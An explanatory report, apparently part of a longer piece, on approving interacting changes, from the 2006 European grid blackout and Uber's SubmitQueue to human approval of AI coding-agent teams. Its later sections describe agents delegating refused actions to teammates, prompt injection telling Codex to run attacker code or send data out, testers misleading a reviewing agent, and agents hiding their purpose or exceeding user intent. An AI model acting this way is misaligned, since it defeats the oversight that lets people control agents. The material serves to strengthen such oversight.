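E.ON's dispatchers decided to connect two sets of conductors in the Landesbergen substation. They expected this to lower the current by about 80 A but had no time to simulate it or consult RWE. When they made the connection at 22:10:11, the current rose by 67 A instead, and two seconds later the protection at RWE's end disconnected the line.

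Other lines overloaded one after another from northern Germany to the south-east. By 22:10:29 the grid had split into three. The western part lost about 9,000 MW of imports, and its frequency fell from 50 to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. About 10,900 MW of generation in the west also shut down, much of it wind power, which made the shortage worse. Automatic systems cut off about 17,000 MW of demand to restore the balance, with staff doing so in a few places. The north-eastern part had too much power, and its frequency rose to 51.4 hertz. Operators rejoined the three parts after 38 minutes and restored normal conditions everywhere in less than two hours.

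E.ON initially blamed "errors of human assessment", according to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself* (2006). The most obvious error was the mistaken connection at Landesbergen, but UCTE does not count it as a cause because the grid was already insecure. The two main causes UCTE identifies are the breach of the N-1 rule and poor coordination between the operators after the plan changed.

ERGEG's *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), a report by European energy regulators, focuses more on the lack of a fixed procedure. E.ON's rules required dispatchers to check the N-1 rule before switching off the line, but apparently let them choose whether to calculate or estimate. ERGEG wanted formal rules on when a new calculation is necessary, especially before and after a planned disconnection. This seems a better remedy than telling dispatchers to be more careful, because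 they had switched off the same line several times without trouble, so an estimate looked good enough to them.

ERGEG also points out that E.ON had time to reconnect the line over the river, which would have delayed the ship. E.ON could also have paid power stations to change their output, but German law and its own procedures required dispatchers to try measures without direct costs first. E.ON saw no immediate need for this until 22:07, and by then it would have taken too long.

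UCTE investigated its own members, and the chairman of its committee came from TenneT, one of the companies involved. Neither UCTE nor ERGEG independently audited what the operators told them. The exact sequence of failures is well established because equipment across Europe recorded it, but the evidence for who told whom about the protection settings comes from the companies' own accounts.

### Checking planned outages now

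UCTE recommended that every operator run N-1 simulations regularly during live operation, connect them to its alarms, and include relevant failures in neighbouring grids. E.ON's control centre had no automatic tool for this in 2006, although most other UCTE members ran such analyses regularly. UCTE also wanted operators to simulate their emergency measures in advance. A simulation of the connection at Landesbergen would have shown that it would raise the current.

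EU rules adopted in 2017 made much of this compulsory. Each transmission operator must repeat its N-1 analysis at least every 15 minutes. When planning outages, operators combine their data into a common grid model, and regional centres help them look for outages that would be safe separately but not together. Any change to an outage date that others have already accepted needs a new check for conflicts. If E.ON had run the analysis every 15 minutes in 2006, it would have found the breach by about 21:54, leaving a quarter of an hour to reconnect the line.

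The simulation can show that two outages conflict, but people still decide which one to postpone, taking into account that a repair crew may be available for only one week or a ship may need a particular tide. They also decide whether to pay power stations to change their output or accept a delay, and they have to notice when the model is missing something, such as a new protection setting.

Some grid operators are testing AI that recommends how to relieve overloads. RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, has organised competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants write programs to keep a simulated grid within its limits. TenneT has tried GridOptions, a tool that searches for ways to relieve the next day's overloads by switching equipment and shows several to a human operator.

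Tools like these could help in a situation like the one at 22:08, when dispatchers had about two minutes to choose a measure and guessed wrong. But they depend on the same data as any other analysis, so a program that used E.ON's forecast from 3 November would have recommended measures for a grid that still had the Conneforde–Diele line.

### When an approval stops being valid

The two accidents call for different remedies. On Piper Alpha, the operators could not see the valve permit, so linking it to the pump permit or locking the pump's valves could have saved them. E.ON already knew about the ship, the construction at Borken and the other planned outages, so displaying all the permits on one board would not have helped it much. It had also checked the plan with its neighbours, but the companies didn't repeat the check in full after the plan changed. E.ON needed a rule that cancelled the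 old approval as soon as the shipyard asked for a new time.

An approval holds only for the conditions under which the approver gave it. For the ship, these included the hour, the other lines in service and the reduced trade with the Netherlands. Moving the disconnection by three hours changed at least two of them, so it was a new request for the grid operators, even though someone at the shipyard would have seen only a different time.

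A person approving AI agents' plans could record the conditions each approval depends on, and software could check that they still hold just before the agent acts. In the online shop described at the start, the engineer might approve the database upgrade on condition that a recent backup exists. If another agent then deletes the backups, the approval lapses, even though the upgrade itself has not changed. The software should apply the same check when an agent is about to undo something. Before an agent switches a pump or a server back on, the software should look for every other job that relies on that equipment being off.

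If one of 20 approved plans changes and the plans interact only in pairs, the approver has to reconsider only 19 of the 190 pairs. When the plans share a limit, as power lines do, software has to test the whole set again.

A system that cancelled approvals after every small change would soon wear out the approver. An agent that starts four minutes late should not normally need permission again. The approver can state a range in advance, such as any time before 06:00 while at least three servers are running, so that only a change outside the range leads to a new request. Setting the range takes some knowledge of the system. A three-hour change to a ship's schedule moved the disconnection to an evening when nobody had reduced the trade in electricity, though three hours might seem a reasonable allowance for a ship.

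## Software changes that pass alone and fail together

E.ON's approval stopped being valid when the shipyard changed the time. The same thing happens all day in software, because every change merged into a shared program alters the conditions under which people approved the changes still waiting to be merged. At some large companies, people review each change separately, and automated tests check the changes together before any of them takes effect.

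Programmers working on the same program share an agreed version called the main branch. To change it, a programmer edits a copy and requests approval by opening a pull request. A colleague, the reviewer, reads the edits and approves or rejects them, and automatic tests check that the program still works.

### A clean merge that breaks the program

Suppose one agent renames a function from "get_price" to "current_price" and updates every place that uses it. A second agent, working from a copy made before the renaming, adds a gift voucher page that calls "get_price". Both versions pass their tests, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with either. The edits are in different files, so Git, the tool most programmers use to combine edits, merges them without a warning. The merged program calls a function that doesn't exist.

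*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. In a text conflict, two changes edit the same lines, or one deletes a file that the other edits, and Git won't merge them. In a build conflict, Git merges the changes but the result won't compile, as would happen to the renamed function in many programming languages. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles and runs but does the wrong thing.

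*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of the third kind. One change makes a price service faster by saving copies of prices it has looked up, and deletes a copy whenever the existing update function changes that price. Another change adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. After both are merged, someone uses the new function to cut a price from 100 to 80, but the service still returns the saved price of 100.

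### How often changes clash

Uber keeps its code in a few very large shared collections, where thousands of engineers can affect each other's work. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) examines nine months of changes to Uber's iPhone and Android apps. When two changes in progress together touched the same parts of the code, the newer one had a 5% chance of breaking the main branch even though each worked alone. With 16 such changes, the newest had a 40% chance of clashing with the others.

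If the newest change had an independent 5% chance of clashing with each of the other 15, the figure would be 54% (1 − 0.95^15). The lower figure suggests some changes are much more prone to clashes than others.

Changes based on older copies of the main branch are also riskier. When the copy was between one and ten hours old, the change had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the main branch. During one week before Uber introduced its remedy, the main branch for the iPhone app worked only 52% of the time.

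Testing changes one at a time, each on top of the last, can catch those that fail together, but it is too slow when there are many changes. If 1,000 changes arrive in a day and each takes 30 minutes to test, the last one waits almost 21 days.

### Seven test builds for three changes

Uber's system, SubmitQueue, tests code changes that a reviewer has already approved. It starts testing a change before the changes ahead of it in the queue have been accepted or rejected. For each change, it runs a test build, which means it combines the code and runs the tests.

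Suppose changes 1, 2 and 3 arrive in that order and might all affect one another. Change 1 needs one build. Change 2 needs two, one with change 1 included and one without it, because change 1 may pass or fail. Change 3 needs four, because each of the first two changes may be accepted or rejected. The i-th change needs 2^(i−1) builds, so n changes could need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 builds, which is seven for three changes and 1,048,575 for twenty.

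Only n of those builds will be used, because each change ends up with one actual history. SubmitQueue therefore estimates how likely each build is to be needed. If p1 and p2 are the chances that changes 1 and 2 pass alone, and c is the chance that they clash, then:

chance that build 1+2 is needed = p1

chance that build 1+2+3 is needed = p1 × (p2 − c)

The table assumes that changes 1 and 2 each have a 90% chance of passing alone and a 5% chance of clashing.

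| Build | Decides | Assumes | Chance it is needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Change 1 | Nothing | 100% |
| 1+2 | Change 2 | 1 passed | 90% |
| 1+2+3 | Change 3 | 1 and 2 passed | 76.5% |
| 1+3 | Change 3 | 1 passed, 2 failed | 13.5% |
| 2 | Change 2 | 1 failed | 10% |
| 2+3 | Change 3 | 1 failed, 2 passed | 9% |
| 3 | Change 3 | 1 and 2 failed | 1% |

A company with machines for only four builds should run the first four, which are enough to decide all three changes in 90% of cases. As results come in, SubmitQueue cancels builds that are no longer needed and starts others. For example, if change 1 passes, SubmitQueue cancels every build that leaves it out.

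The estimates come from a statistical model trained on earlier changes. Its most useful inputs include how many of a change's builds have already passed or failed, and who wrote the change. Changes by developers working on the same feature conflict more often. The model was 97% accurate, though a model that always predicted success would also score well if nearly all changes passed.

These builds test whole sets of changes, so they can reveal interactions that checking every pair would miss. If three changes break the program only when all three are present, build 1+2+3 fails. SubmitQueue then rejects change 3 because it came last, even if it is the most valuable of the three.

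### Setting unrelated changes apart

SubmitQueue also checks whether changes might conflict. Uber's build software divides the code into parts called targets and records which targets depend on which. A change affects the targets it edits and everything that depends on them. If two changes affect the same target, SubmitQueue treats them as possibly conflicting.

If change 3 is unrelated to the other two, it needs only one build, and the total falls from seven to four (1 + 2 + 1). If changes 2 and 3 are unrelated to each other but both might conflict with change 1, changes 2 and 3 need two builds each and the total is five. If all three are unrelated, three builds are enough and the changes can join the main branch in any order.

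Comparing lists of affected targets can miss a conflict when a change adds a new dependency. In the renaming example, the voucher page may belong to a target that had never used the price code. The first change affects the price code and the targets that already use it, and the second affects only the voucher page, so the lists don't overlap. SubmitQueue catches this by combining the dependency records from both changes before looking for overlaps. Only 7.9% of changes to the iPhone app altered those records.

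Most pairs the check flags turn out to be fine. People would find such frequent false alarms tiresome, as doctors do with drug interaction alerts. In SubmitQueue, a false alarm uses some computing time and makes the wait longer, but takes up no one's attention.

### How long developers waited

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues replayed real changes at up to 500 an hour and compared SubmitQueue with an imaginary system whose predictions were always correct. With 500 changes an hour and 500 machines, SubmitQueue's median wait was 1.26 times the perfect system's. The wait was about nine times the perfect system's when every history was treated as equally likely or every change was assumed to pass, and 80 times when related changes were tested one at a time. By 2019 SubmitQueue had run for more than a year, handling thousands of changes a day, and Uber reported that its main branches had stayed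 in working order throughout.

Small changes could still get stuck behind a large one that took up to two hours. In a later article, engineers at Uber proved that a change can safely overtake those ahead if it passes its tests no matter which of those changes are accepted. The proof assumes that a test always gives the same result for the same code, but some tests don't. Uber introduced overtaking in one of its largest code repositories in May 2023. The 95th percentile wait, which one change in 20 exceeds, was 74% shorter in June than in April.

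Someone approving agents' requests can use the same rule. A request that is harmless whatever happens to the others can go ahead at once, while the rest wait.

Letting a change overtake a slower one ahead of it requires many more builds, because the change must pass in all its histories. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a revision that predicts how long each build will take. It tests all of a change's histories only when the change is likely to finish before a slower one ahead, and it skips builds that are unlikely to be needed. Uber introduced the revision in July 2024.

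| Code collection | Builds per change, before and after | 95th percentile wait, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go (mainly servers) | 3.39 → 1.85 | 33.7 → 18.6 minutes |
| iPhone apps | 4.93 → 2.57 | 14.9 → 9.9 minutes |
| Android apps | 5.43 → 1.96 | 25.4 → 17.3 minutes |

Across the three collections, testing resources fell by an average of about 53%, processor time by 44% and the 95th percentile wait by 37%. Uber compared the weeks before and after the change, so a different mix of work could explain part of the improvement. Still, the method used only two or three builds per change, though in theory it could need a million builds for 20 changes.

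The number may not stay so low. In *Slashing CI Costs at Uber*, Lin, Juloori and Williams (2025) expect AI coding assistants to raise the rate of changes, leaving more changes waiting at any moment and making overtaking more expensive.

### Testing a batch and splitting it

A method that takes less computing is to combine a batch of changes and test them once. If the batch passes, all of the changes go ahead. If it fails, the system has to search for the cause.

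In the simplest version, the system then tests each change in a failed batch separately. If each change fails with probability f, independently of the others, the average number of test runs per change for batches of size k is:

1/k + 1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of changes that fail | Runs per 100 changes, batches of 4 | Runs per 100 changes, batches of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 29 | 21 |
| 8.5% | 55 | 82 |
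| 40% | 112 | 106 |

Testing 100 changes one at a time takes 100 runs. Large batches work best when failures are very rare, but at a failure rate of 8.5%, roughly that of test builds of Google's Chrome browser, about three-quarters of batches of 16 fail. Batches of four stop saving work when about 29% of changes fail. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (Fallahzadeh, Bavand and Rigby, 2023) reports that better ways of splitting failed batches can raise this limit to around 40%. Its simulations with data from Chrome and the telecoms company Ericsson showed that batches of four could reduce test execution by up to 75%.

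The simple version can also fail to find which changes clash, a worse flaw for anyone looking for interactions. If changes 2 and 7 in a batch of eight clash, the batch fails, but each change passes when tested alone. Splitting the batch into 1–4 and 5–8 doesn't help, because both halves pass. The system has to test the second half on top of the first, adding changes in order until the tests fail.

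The software company SAP searches this way for its HANA database, according to *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025). Every day it combines changes that have passed individual tests and runs a longer set of tests on the combination. If something fails, it repeatedly halves the sequence to find the change at which the failure begins. The failed batches in that study contained about 18 changes on average, so this would usually take four or five more rounds. In the example, the search would find change 7, although change 2 is equally part of the problem.

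A failed batch also delays the harmless changes in it. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues describe a queue for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The queue tested each batch for about four hours and rejected the whole batch if anything failed. Staff then had to find the change responsible while developers waited for another round.

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, offers a merge queue that tests several changes at once, assuming for each that those ahead of it will pass. When one fails, the queue has to retest those behind it. Software that combines changes can also introduce errors. On 23 April 2026, a fault in this queue undid earlier changes when the queue merged two or more pull requests together in a common format. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 projects. The incident lasted more than four and a half hours (GitHub, *Incident with Pull Requests*,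 2026). Reviewing each pull request more carefully could not have prevented it.

### More code for reviewers to read

SubmitQueue tests combinations automatically, but a person still reviews each change before it joins the queue. Coding agents have given those reviewers many more changes to review. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, told the podcast AI & I that agents opened 17 million pull requests on the site in March 2026.

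*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviews 50 articles and policies about the strain AI puts on code review, and finds that a shortage of reviewers is the most common complaint. It cites figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work. The median time its customers' pull requests spent in review was 441.5% longer in periods of highest AI use than in periods of lowest use, and the number merged without any review was 31.3% higher. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

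It is less clear whether review is getting laxer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human work. However, 40.1% of the agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written code appears to get more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Treude and Baltes add that some developers now review code in their conversations with the agent, which leaves no trace on the pull request.

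Some projects have responded by accepting code from fewer people. The web browser project Ladybird takes code only from its own maintainers, and Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for. These rules save reviewers time but also turn away newcomers who might have become reviewers.

### How often agents' changes conflict

Xu and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same project. They then took one such pair from each of several hundred projects and tried to merge it. Git reported a text conflict in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds. Pairs from different kinds were rare, and the projects they came from may differ in other ways. Ten open pull requests form 45 pairs, so at the lower rate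 about nine pairs would conflict.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested 107,026 agent pull requests against the main version of each project and found text conflicts in 27.67% of them. It left out requests that had already been merged, so the rate for all agent work is probably lower. Small changes conflicted less often, at about 10% in a group with a median of two altered lines, compared with nearly 30% in a group with a median of 25.

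Text conflicts waste time, but Git stops the merge, so nobody approves one unknowingly. Conflicts that Git doesn't detect are more dangerous, and estimates of how common they are vary widely. Xia and colleagues had agents repeat 417 pairs of past changes to Django, a framework for building websites, without seeing each other's work. Only one of 834 runs produced a combination that failed a test both changes had passed separately. But when the researchers deliberately altered a function that an agent had been told to use, the combination failed in 97% of runs.

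The low figure comes from changes that reviewers had already accepted, and the researchers had discarded pairs with text conflicts. The high figure comes from tasks designed to clash. Neither gives the rate for unreviewed work by agents. To measure that, someone would have to record what parallel agents produce before people fix it.

### What carries over to approving agents

With SubmitQueue, the reviewer decides only whether a change is worth making and well written, and machines test it in combination with the other waiting changes. The same division of work would greatly help a person approving 20 requests from agents.

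Testing changes together works for code because a company can try the combination on a copy before anyone depends on it. A company can test many agent actions the same way, such as changing a server's settings or reorganising a database, but it can't email every customer as a test. For actions like that, the approver needs either a simulation, like those grid operators use for power lines, or a rule that limits the combined effect.

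Tests also catch only the problems that someone thought to test for. Before Uber launched a new version of its rider app, developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes, and each had passed its tests. Together the changes made the app much slower, and engineers spent hours finding the ones responsible.

For *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 581 code changes for 18 real projects, with about 32 waiting in each queue. Some changes clashed, some depended on others, and some were safe only as a complete group. Depending on the project, the ordinary tests could not detect 12% to 42% of these relations. In every project, three simple programs that merged whatever passed the tests scored zero for handling the whole queue safely.

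Six AI models tried the same task and could both read the changes and run the tests. They handled a queue perfectly in 8 of 324 runs, and 69.8% of runs ended with an unsafe merge. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, are no longer the strongest available. Real queues should be easier, because the researchers filled these with changes that interact.

The models' main difficulty seems to have been noticing the interactions. They found only 35% to 58% of the important ones, but respected at least 98% of those they wrote down. Given a correct list, they scored 22 to 50 percentage points higher on groups of related changes. Nobody has given human reviewers the same queues, but a list of known interactions would probably help them at least as much.

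Agents may also be able to avoid some clashes before anyone has to approve their changes. When Xia and colleagues gave an agent a short, accurate message about the other change, it avoided the failure in 82% of runs. The researchers wrote those messages from a finished change, but real agents would have to describe work still in progress.

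## Approving the work of agent teams today

A developer who runs several coding agents without a system like Uber's has to watch for clashes between them. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026), who makes Mac apps, describes a normal day with one agent fixing a bug, another building a feature, a third working on the website and a fourth helping with marketing. The agents couldn't see each other's work, so Groth tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code, and copied bug reports by hand from one conversation to another.

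In late August 2026, Groth began using one agent per project to create and coordinate the others. Symbols in each conversation's title showed whether the work was ready for a decision, needed input or was stuck. Within two weeks the agents had made more changes to one app than Groth had in five years, and Groth had become the bottleneck. The makers of the main coding tools now offer features meant to address this problem.

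### Who answers when an agent asks

In a Claude Code agent team, a lead session creates other sessions, called teammates, and gives them tasks. The feature was experimental and off by default in October 2026. When a teammate needs permission to run a command, the prompt appears in the lead's session and the person answers it there, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. No agent can answer for the person. If one agent tells another that the user has agreed, auto mode's classifier treats the claim as untrusted. An agent also can't get around a refusal by handing the action to a teammate.

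These rules address a failure that Reid and colleagues describe, in which an agent without permission to do something asks an agent that has permission to do it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. They recommend giving each helper only the permissions its task requires and checking again at every sensitive action.

Other parts of the design make it easier to approve too much. Teammates start with the lead's permission settings, so if the user has turned off prompts for the lead, the whole team starts without them. Anthropic suggests allowing common operations in advance if the prompts become too frequent. That saves time, but permission to restart a server is riskier when five agents can use it at once.

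Teammates also don't receive the lead's conversation with the user. If the user tells the lead to leave the payment system alone, a teammate will know this only if the lead passes it on or the project's instruction file mentions it. Missing limits of this kind caused most of the classifier errors that Yang and colleagues found.

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, requests from all the agents also go to the user, unless the user has handed approvals to a separate reviewing agent. As of May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a background agent could ask for approval while the user was looking at the main conversation. Each request is labeled with the conversation it came from, which the user can open before answering. Codex keeps at most six conversations open at once by default. The label helps the user understand one agent's request, but the user still has to remember what up to five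 others are doing.

### Approving a whole plan

Claude Code users push back on whole plans far more often than on single requests. In agent teams, a teammate can send a plan to the lead for approval, but Claude Code approves it as soon as it arrives, before either the lead or the user reviews it. The teammate's edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks, so the user may answer many small requests without ever reading the plan that connects them.

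Dynamic workflows, a separate feature, come closer to letting one person approve a joint plan. Claude writes a script that can run dozens or hundreds of agents. Before the script starts, the user sees a list of the planned phases and can run the script, read it or cancel, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*.

How often the user sees this prompt depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, it appears before every run, unless the user has chosen to stop being asked about a particular saved workflow. In auto mode, now the default, it appears only until the user first says yes. Someone who approves a harmless research job on Monday won't be asked on Tuesday about a script that edits 500 files. In auto mode, a setting called ultracode, which lets Claude decide when to write a workflow, removes even the first prompt.

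The list of phases can't show everything the agents will do. In one of Anthropic's examples, the first agent lists the files in a folder and the script then starts another agent for each file, so nobody knows at the time of approval how many agents will run. After approval, the agents' actions still go through permission checks, the classifier doesn't treat the script's instructions as the user's own, and the user can pause the run or stop a single agent.

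A person can also approve limits for the whole group instead of a plan. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification that lists the agents, their tools and data, the points where a person must decide, and what the group as a whole may do. Software outside the agents enforces the specification while they work. In the four-server example, the specification could require two servers to stay up, and the software would hold back the third restart no matter which agent asked for it. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of parts of this design.

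### One screen for every agent

Claude Code's agent view, still a research preview, lists a user's background sessions from every project, with those that need an answer near the top. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, the user can select a session, read what it wants to run and reply without opening the full conversation. A small language model writes a one-line summary for each session. Teammates and other helpers that a session starts don't appear as separate rows.

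This screen clearly shows which agents are waiting. But it groups sessions by state or folder, so two requests that affect the same database may appear far apart. When a session opens a pull request, the pull request's number turns green once the tests pass and no review is blocking it. Anthropic advises the user to review and merge it then. Two green pull requests can still clash, so the second needs retesting after the first is merged.

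Both companies try to prevent clashes by keeping the agents' files apart. A session started from agent view moves into its own copy of the project, called a worktree, before it edits anything. Anthropic says a command called "/batch" divides one large change among five to 30 agents, each with its own copy. Agent teams don't use separate copies. If two teammates edit the same file, one overwrites the other's work, so the user should give each teammate different files.

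heise online's *Multiple AI agents orchestrating with OpenAI's Codex app* reports that Codex uses worktrees too, so that agents can work on the same project "simultaneously and without conflicts". That is true while they work, but the conflicts can still appear when somebody merges the copies. Worktrees also protect only files. The four agents in the online shop could each have a separate copy of the code and would still share a database, a payment server and the customers.

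Reid and colleagues suggest giving overseers a diagram of how information flows between agents, and a standard form for each handover of work that states the task, sender and receiver. In the AI Village episode, such a diagram might have shown how belief in an imaginary contact list spread. It would not help with the shop's agents, which don't communicate with each other. A diagram for approving combined plans should connect agents that intend to change the same thing, whether or not they communicate.

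### Sorting 60 requests

Suppose the shop now has more agents, and they send the engineer 60 requests in an hour. At 30 seconds each, reading them takes half an hour. Checking all 1,770 pairs at the same rate would take almost 15 hours.

Reid and colleagues recommend sorting requests into risk tiers. Software can decide low-risk actions that are easy to undo, while people decide those that are irreversible, unfamiliar, high in impact or directed at the outside world. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batches, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and the person reviews all of its changes together. The engineer could combine the two methods like this:

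| Type of decision | Requests | Examples | Engineer's time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic | 36 | Reading logs, running tests, deleting files that software can recreate | None |
| Three batches of six | 18 | Price changes, server restarts, new web pages | 9 minutes to read, 22.5 minutes to check 45 pairs |
| Individual | 6 | Deleting customer records, paying a supplier | 12 minutes, at two minutes each |

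The total is 43.5 minutes. The engineer has compared only 45 of the 1,770 pairs, so what goes into each batch matters a great deal.

A bad request can go unnoticed in a batch. Suppose five of the six price changes are cuts of 10% and the sixth is, by mistake, a cut of 90%. A summary that reads "six price cuts averaging 23%" sounds like an ordinary sale. The engineer would probably catch the mistake if the summary also gave the largest cut.

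A batch can also reveal that two requests interact. The shop pays $70 for a pair of shoes and sells them for $100. One agent proposes 20% off for new customers, and another proposes 20% off all shoes. Either discount alone lowers the price to $80, leaving a $10 profit. A new customer who buys shoes gets both discounts and pays $64, so the shop loses $6 on each pair. An engineer who receives the two requests half an hour apart could easily approve both. The requests appear side by side in a batch of price changes, but would be separated if batches were sorted by agent.

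The engineer should be able to refuse one request in a batch and approve the rest. The software then has to recheck the remaining requests, because the refused action may have been needed to make another one safe, as the switch to the standby database was in the first section.

A less obvious weakness of sorting by risk is that a request's tier can depend on other requests. Suppose one agent asks to delete last year's sales reports. The software allows this automatically because it can recreate the reports from the order records. Another agent asks to delete last year's order records, and the engineer approves because the reports preserve the totals. Each deletion is safe only if the other doesn't happen. A conflict check therefore needs to cover all 60 requests, including those no person will see.

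### A limit on each approver's load

Reid and colleagues want each organisation to set its own maximum review load for each person, risk tier and period. When the load exceeds that limit, the system must slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

If the shop's limit is 40 minutes of review in an hour, the 60 requests exceed it by 3.5 minutes. Pausing the agents behind one of the batches saves 10.5 minutes and reduces the load to 33 minutes. Letting the extra requests wait would be worse if the agents kept working at the same rate, because the engineer would fall almost half an hour behind over an eight-hour shift. By then, some of the requests would describe a system that had changed.

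Pausing an agent can cause trouble too, as Waymo's stationary cars did in San Francisco. An agent that has taken the payment server offline should finish restarting it before pausing. Adding a second approver can also cause problems, because each person may approve one of two requests that are harmful together. To prevent this, the software would have to send related requests to the same person.

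Reid and colleagues suggest detecting when an approver is overloaded by tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each request, and how often the approver escalates or overrides a decision. An approver who stops reading the requests will clear the queue quickly, so the first two measures can look their best when requests are getting the least scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that fail to rise when the agents' work becomes more complex. But people also get faster with experience. The researchers warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure. For example, an approver could leave each request open for a minute before approving it.

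### Planting bad requests

A more direct test is to insert requests known to be bad and count how many the approver refuses. The software must block the planted action even if the approver allows it, as it did in Anthropic's trial. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying real cases, including near misses. People first judge these cases with plenty of time, and the organisation then compares their answers with approvers' decisions under a normal load to see how much the load affects those decisions.

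Measuring a catch rate reliably with planted requests takes many hours. If the engineer receives one planted request an hour and refuses 16 of the first 20, the measured catch rate is 80%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Narrowing the range to about ten points either side takes roughly 60 planted requests, or 60 hours of approving. This is practical for judging a team over a month, but too slow to show that one person is getting tired over an afternoon.

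Mitchell and colleagues propose that an approver who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Planting errors may also help approvers notice real ones, because harmful requests become less rare. However, if the planted requests look artificial, approvers will learn to recognise them, and the measured detection rate will be higher than the rate for real errors.

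Planted errors would be especially useful for measuring how well people judge joint outcomes, because an approver who refuses every obviously dangerous command might still approve both discounts on the shoes. A company could plant similar pairs, some close together and some half an hour apart, and count how often the approver catches them. Running the same test with three agents and then ten would show how quickly the catch rate falls as agents are added.

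First-hand accounts can't supply these numbers. Groth quotes a developer who runs up to ten agents at once, switches between tasks perhaps 100 times as often as five years ago, and ends the day with a "fried" brain. This shows that the work is tiring, but not how many clashes the developer misses.

### Losing the skill to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than tiredness, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared that operator is when the machine fails. An engineer who only approves database changes gradually gets worse at planning them, and so at spotting errors in an agent's plan. A beginner who only approves changes may never learn these skills.

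They also describe a possible feedback loop in which companies use people's approvals to train agents. Tired approvers tend to accept plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so this training could produce agents whose plans are even easier to approve without thinking.

The argument that engineers may lose the ability to judge an agent's plan rests partly on decades of research on earlier automation. The evidence about current AI is thinner and includes developers' own reports and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A study of essay writing is weak evidence of how fast an experienced engineer would lose that ability. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is not enough to predict how long the decline takes.

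Some of their proposed remedies apply at the moment of decision. The approver can write down a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" The engineer in the example couldn't do this for 60 requests an hour, but could for the six individual ones. For agent teams, a useful question would be "Which other pending request could make this one unsafe?"

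Other remedies protect skill over a longer period. People can regularly do the underlying job without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. Employers can stop rewarding people for how much work they approve and assign approvals to someone who doesn't benefit from granting them. That last step is impossible for a developer working alone, who wants the agents' work finished and is also the only person checking it. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike tools that make them rely less on AI.

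They expect some readers to propose better explanations as a solution. They reply that explanations help, but that using one takes the same critical skills that fade with long use of AI, and that an explanation can itself be wrong. They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act.

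### Leaving routine approval to software

OpenAI's approach is to ask people far less often. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files but can't freely use the network, and it needs approval to leave. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that makes this decision instead of the user.

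In an example from OpenAI's own work, 9,280 of 10,000 agent actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the remaining three. At 30 seconds a request, reviewing three requests instead of 720 cuts the user's work from six hours to a minute and a half.

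According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent sees a shortened transcript and the exact request. It stops the current work after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. After a refusal, the user can approve one retry of the same action, but the reviewing agent checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing agent caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which Codex went further than the user wanted. It caught 99.3% of cases in which hidden instructions told Codex to run an attacker's code or send data out. That figure drops to 90.2% when the cases also include deleting and altering data, though the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. The agent also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely gets in the way, but the users may have been wrong to approve some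 of those requests.

Trębacz and colleagues don't present it as a guarantee. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewing agent, and harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox never reach it. An agent deliberately hiding its purpose could write a request that looks harmless. Like Claude Code's classifier, the reviewing agent judges one proposed action at a time, so it could miss actions that are harmful only in combination.

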